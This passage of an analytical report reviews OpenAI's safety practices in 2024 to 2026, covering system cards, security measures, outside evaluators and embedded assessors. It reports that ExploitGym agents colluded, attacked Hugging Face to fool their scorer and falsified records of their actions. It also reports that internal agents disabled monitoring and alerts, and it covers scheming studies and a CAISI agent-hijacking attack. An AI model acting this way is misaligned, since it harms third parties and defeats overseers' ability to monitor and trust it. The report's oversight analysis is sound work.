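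In a second pause the same month, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them.

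OpenAI went further on 18 November in its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI has introduced safety cases as part of this system. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central control can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

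The stage reviews come closer to the 2024 promise than either framework does, because they apply the same approach from training to release. They also add a check before employees start using a model, which launch rules alone would not cover. Their value will depend on what each review requires of a model and whether the committee can influence the decisions.

OpenAI still does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety* news list for 7 October to 9 November 2026 includes model reports and a new version of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. The November post changed OpenAI's practice without replacing the April 2025 framework.

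### System cards and other safety reports

OpenAI sometimes published system cards late even before the September 2024 post. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's card in August. In the months after the post, it published cards for the full version of o1, the video generator Sora, and the web-browsing agent Operator.

The first clear lapse was deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan, without a system card. In its update for the Paris summit that month, OpenAI promised one "before we expand access". It kept that promise, publishing the card on 25 February as it opened the tool to more subscribers. By then, customers had used the tool for three weeks without a public account of its risks.

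OpenAI never published a separate system card for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025. It told TechCrunch that the model would not have one because it was not a frontier model. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated the next day, OpenAI promised to publish test results and its reasons for release for "major deployments", but did not define the term. GPT-4.1 may well fall outside that promise, but if so, OpenAI can avoid publishing a report by deciding that a model is not important enough.

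In May 2025 OpenAI opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page that compares its models on harmful content, factual errors, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and other measures. This is the clearest example of a new way to share safety work. OpenAI can update the hub after a model launches, whereas a system card describes the model at launch. But the hub shows only some results, and readers cannot tell from scores alone why OpenAI thought a model safe enough to release.

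By late 2026 OpenAI was also publishing shorter reports between major cards. On 7 October it posted a safety update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on 26 October it covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. These reports help readers follow frequent releases, but the full case for a model's safety may be spread across several documents.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The August and September pauses support that reply. Robinson's complaint does not prove that any particular report was wrong, but he knew how OpenAI produced them.

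### The safety teams after the reorganisation

In February 2025, five months after announcing the reorganisation, OpenAI still described a separate preparedness team that identified and measured potentially catastrophic capabilities. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams.

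OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they still form one team. This matters for the release rules because a model's dangers can combine, as the argument over cyber capability and autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex showed. OpenAI had listed a "Head of Preparedness" in the Frontier Governance Framework among those who could propose changes to the framework, but in its August statement the company did not say who, if anyone, held that post.

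## Security measures and outside testing

Release rules protect the public only if a model stays inside OpenAI until the company decides to release it, and the security measures in the September 2024 post are meant to keep it there. Outside testing gives people who do not work for OpenAI a chance to find problems its staff have missed.

### The four security measures

Internal information segmentation limits what each employee can access, so a dishonest insider, or an outsider who steals an employee's password, can reach only part of the system. William Saunders testified that engineers could have taken GPT-4, which is the kind of weakness segmentation is supposed to fix.

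Some of the most detailed public information on what OpenAI did next comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited sensitive projects to small groups of approved employees, moved much of its proprietary technology onto offline systems and blocked internet connections unless staff approved them. In its published security terms, OpenAI also promises to limit access by job role and to keep testing and production systems separate, but those terms cover customers' data, not research secrets.

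Round-the-clock security staff help OpenAI detect intruders sooner, which leaves them less time to copy data. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also expanded its security staff. Hardening the research infrastructure is the vaguest of the measures. It protects the computers on which OpenAI trains and stores its models from theft and tampering, and it includes the restrictions on internet connections.

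An ISAC, the shared warning centre that OpenAI was considering, would help AI companies prepare for attacks that others in the industry had already faced. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. It is unclear whether that centre is operating or whether OpenAI has joined it. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This sharing is part of an ISAC's job, but the forum does it only for a handful of large companies.

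### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model tries to exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype used only internally. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found each other on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

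Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although media accounts often described the attack as a search for the answers. Some also falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

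According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but the attack had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI said its products and customer data were unaffected.

OpenAI was slow to notice. The dates below come from its technical report and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

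| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents communicate with each other in a way OpenAI had not expected |
| Early July | Agents cause an outage in an internal system |
| 8 July | The ExploitGym run begins |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
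| 19 July | An internal tool flags unusual activity involving digital identities |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility publicly |

OpenAI learned of the attack about nine days after it began and four days after the victim announced it. In its report, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

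The evidence about the agents' behaviour is better than the evidence about OpenAI's response. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models. The three spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, with a lot of help from AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them computing credits, and they used roughly $400,000 worth. The company could redact non-public information.

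The investigators' scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and remedies. The detection dates therefore rest largely on OpenAI's own account. The investigators also acknowledged that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and wrote that this had influenced some of their judgment calls but not their main conclusions.

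### Whether the 2024 measures covered this threat

The 2024 measures seem designed to defend against people. Segmentation limits what employees can see, security staff watch for intruders, and an ISAC shares information about hostile hackers. In July 2026, however, the attackers were programs that OpenAI itself had started, and much of the harm was done to another company.

OpenAI could fairly answer that good security does not depend on who the attacker is. A system that gives each user only the access it needs should constrain an agent as well as an employee. The alert of 19 July also came from fairly conventional monitoring for misuse of digital identities. In 2024, OpenAI had promised to adapt its security as "the threat model and the risk profiles of our models change". On this reading, OpenAI had the right principles but applied them badly.

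That answer is only partly convincing. Conventional monitoring looks for unauthorized activity, but OpenAI had put these agents on the network and told them to hack test targets. Someone watching the network would have had trouble telling a sanctioned attack from the start of an unsanctioned one. OpenAI was also running the models without the safeguards it uses in its public products. To catch the problem early, staff needed to monitor the agents' reasoning and tool use, which the 2024 post does not mention.

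After the incident, OpenAI said it had begun to monitor both more closely, and it tightened the isolation of its test environments and their internet access. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Later events support them. In October, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, which would leave security staff unable to respond even if they were on duty day and night.

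An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) would not have stopped the attack, but it might have helped a little. On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the intrusion as a possible victim, and a routine exchange of technical evidence might have led OpenAI to its own agents sooner.

### The states respond

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The coalition said OpenAI had "released" the model, which is misleading because the prototype that led the attack was internal.

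California went furthest. Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If this is right, the Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case of a fairly common problem. But the count depends on what qualifies as losing control, and no court has tested it yet.

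California and OpenAI also disagree about how far OpenAI cooperated with the state's investigation. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

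Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. More seriously, the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and wants binding orders to change how the company works. Such orders could turn some of OpenAI's voluntary security practices into legal duties.

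### Government institutes and Los Alamos

The 2024 agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes produced the clearest examples of outside testing that led to fixes. The institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. CAISI's experts at first thought that attackers could not use the flaws. Then they combined them with a technique for hijacking an AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business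 day. CAISI had early access to the product but ran its attacks on the released version, so customers were already using ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found the flaws.

UK AISI began testing the safeguards meant to keep people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons in May 2025. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, retrained some of its filters and corrected how it enforced its policies.

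UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still get around them near the end of the project, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably get an ordinary attacker banned. OpenAI chose these examples and had an incentive to pick flattering ones. Still, it described specific weaknesses in its own products and what it did about them, which is evidence that it acted on this recommendation.

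OpenAI and Los Alamos, the US national laboratory, announced a joint study in July 2024, two months before the committee's recommendations. They planned to have experts and novices carry out harmless laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, to learn how much the model improved their practical skills. In January 2025 OpenAI also agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at the national laboratories to use rather than test.

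### Private evaluators and the time they get

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who train them. In September 2025, it and OpenAI published joint work on scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' models and tried an early method of reducing it (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

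In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, compared with months in the past. GPT-4 had been tested for about six months. OpenAI replied that it had shortened the process through automated tests and other efficiencies, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

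Both accounts could be true. Automation speeds up routine tests, but it doesn't give outside experts more time to notice something unexpected. The flaws CAISI found looked harmless until its team had spent longer on them. The newspaper also raised the concern that OpenAI tested early versions of models and then released something different. OpenAI's response to the Future of Life Institute partly addresses this. It said it had given assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

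OpenAI also controlled what outside evaluators could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning, but the company's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. About two weeks later, agents running on the same model helped attack Hugging Face. This does not mean METR did its work badly, because it had measured the model on software tasks, while the danger came from how OpenAI ran thousands of agents together, some of them on a prototype it had no plans to sell.

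Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident because the problems arose much earlier. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but it is right about the facts of this case.

### The dismissed researchers

On 12 September 2026, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked closely on matters involving outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, and Balesni had been coordinating with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable.

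The researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, and published the letter on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said OpenAI had been writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Wang had accidentally opened an executive's confidential email because the IT department had failed to remove access she no longer needed. She said she had reported it within minutes.

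Their larger complaint was that the firings would frighten the remaining employees, because nobody would know what was allowed if normal conduct from one month could get someone fired the next. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's promise on access.

OpenAI said the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. A company can have good reasons to protect such information and to keep the details of a personnel case private, but without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

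OpenAI and the researchers contradict each other on whether the policies were clear. Even if OpenAI is right, the researchers may still be right about the effect, because an employee who has just seen METR's main technical contact lose his job will probably be more careful about what he tells METR.

### The embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good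 Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of monitoring under discussion | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
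| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one internal one | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its interpretability researchers work inside OpenAI | Some lessons as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information. Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI request one simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce may say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. This is an improvement on June, when METR needed approval for its whole text. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI had already listed time to fix problems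 before publication among its principles for assessors. A delay is reasonable when a report could help attackers, but it would also let OpenAI postpone bad news.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can go to the committee directly if that fails. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because the committee otherwise gets most of its information from management.

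Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

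Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners, but agreed that they did not meet the pledge and thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. That description is fair, because the work is done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and, though it may be useful, is not really independent testing.

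*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published before the agreements by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, offers a standard to compare them with. It recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, whereas Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months. It also recommends that assessments cover model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' security controls and permissions. OpenAI's assessors are working on alignment and monitoring, but none of the four has a stated focus on the security controls, which failed in July. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it too will cover alignment tests.
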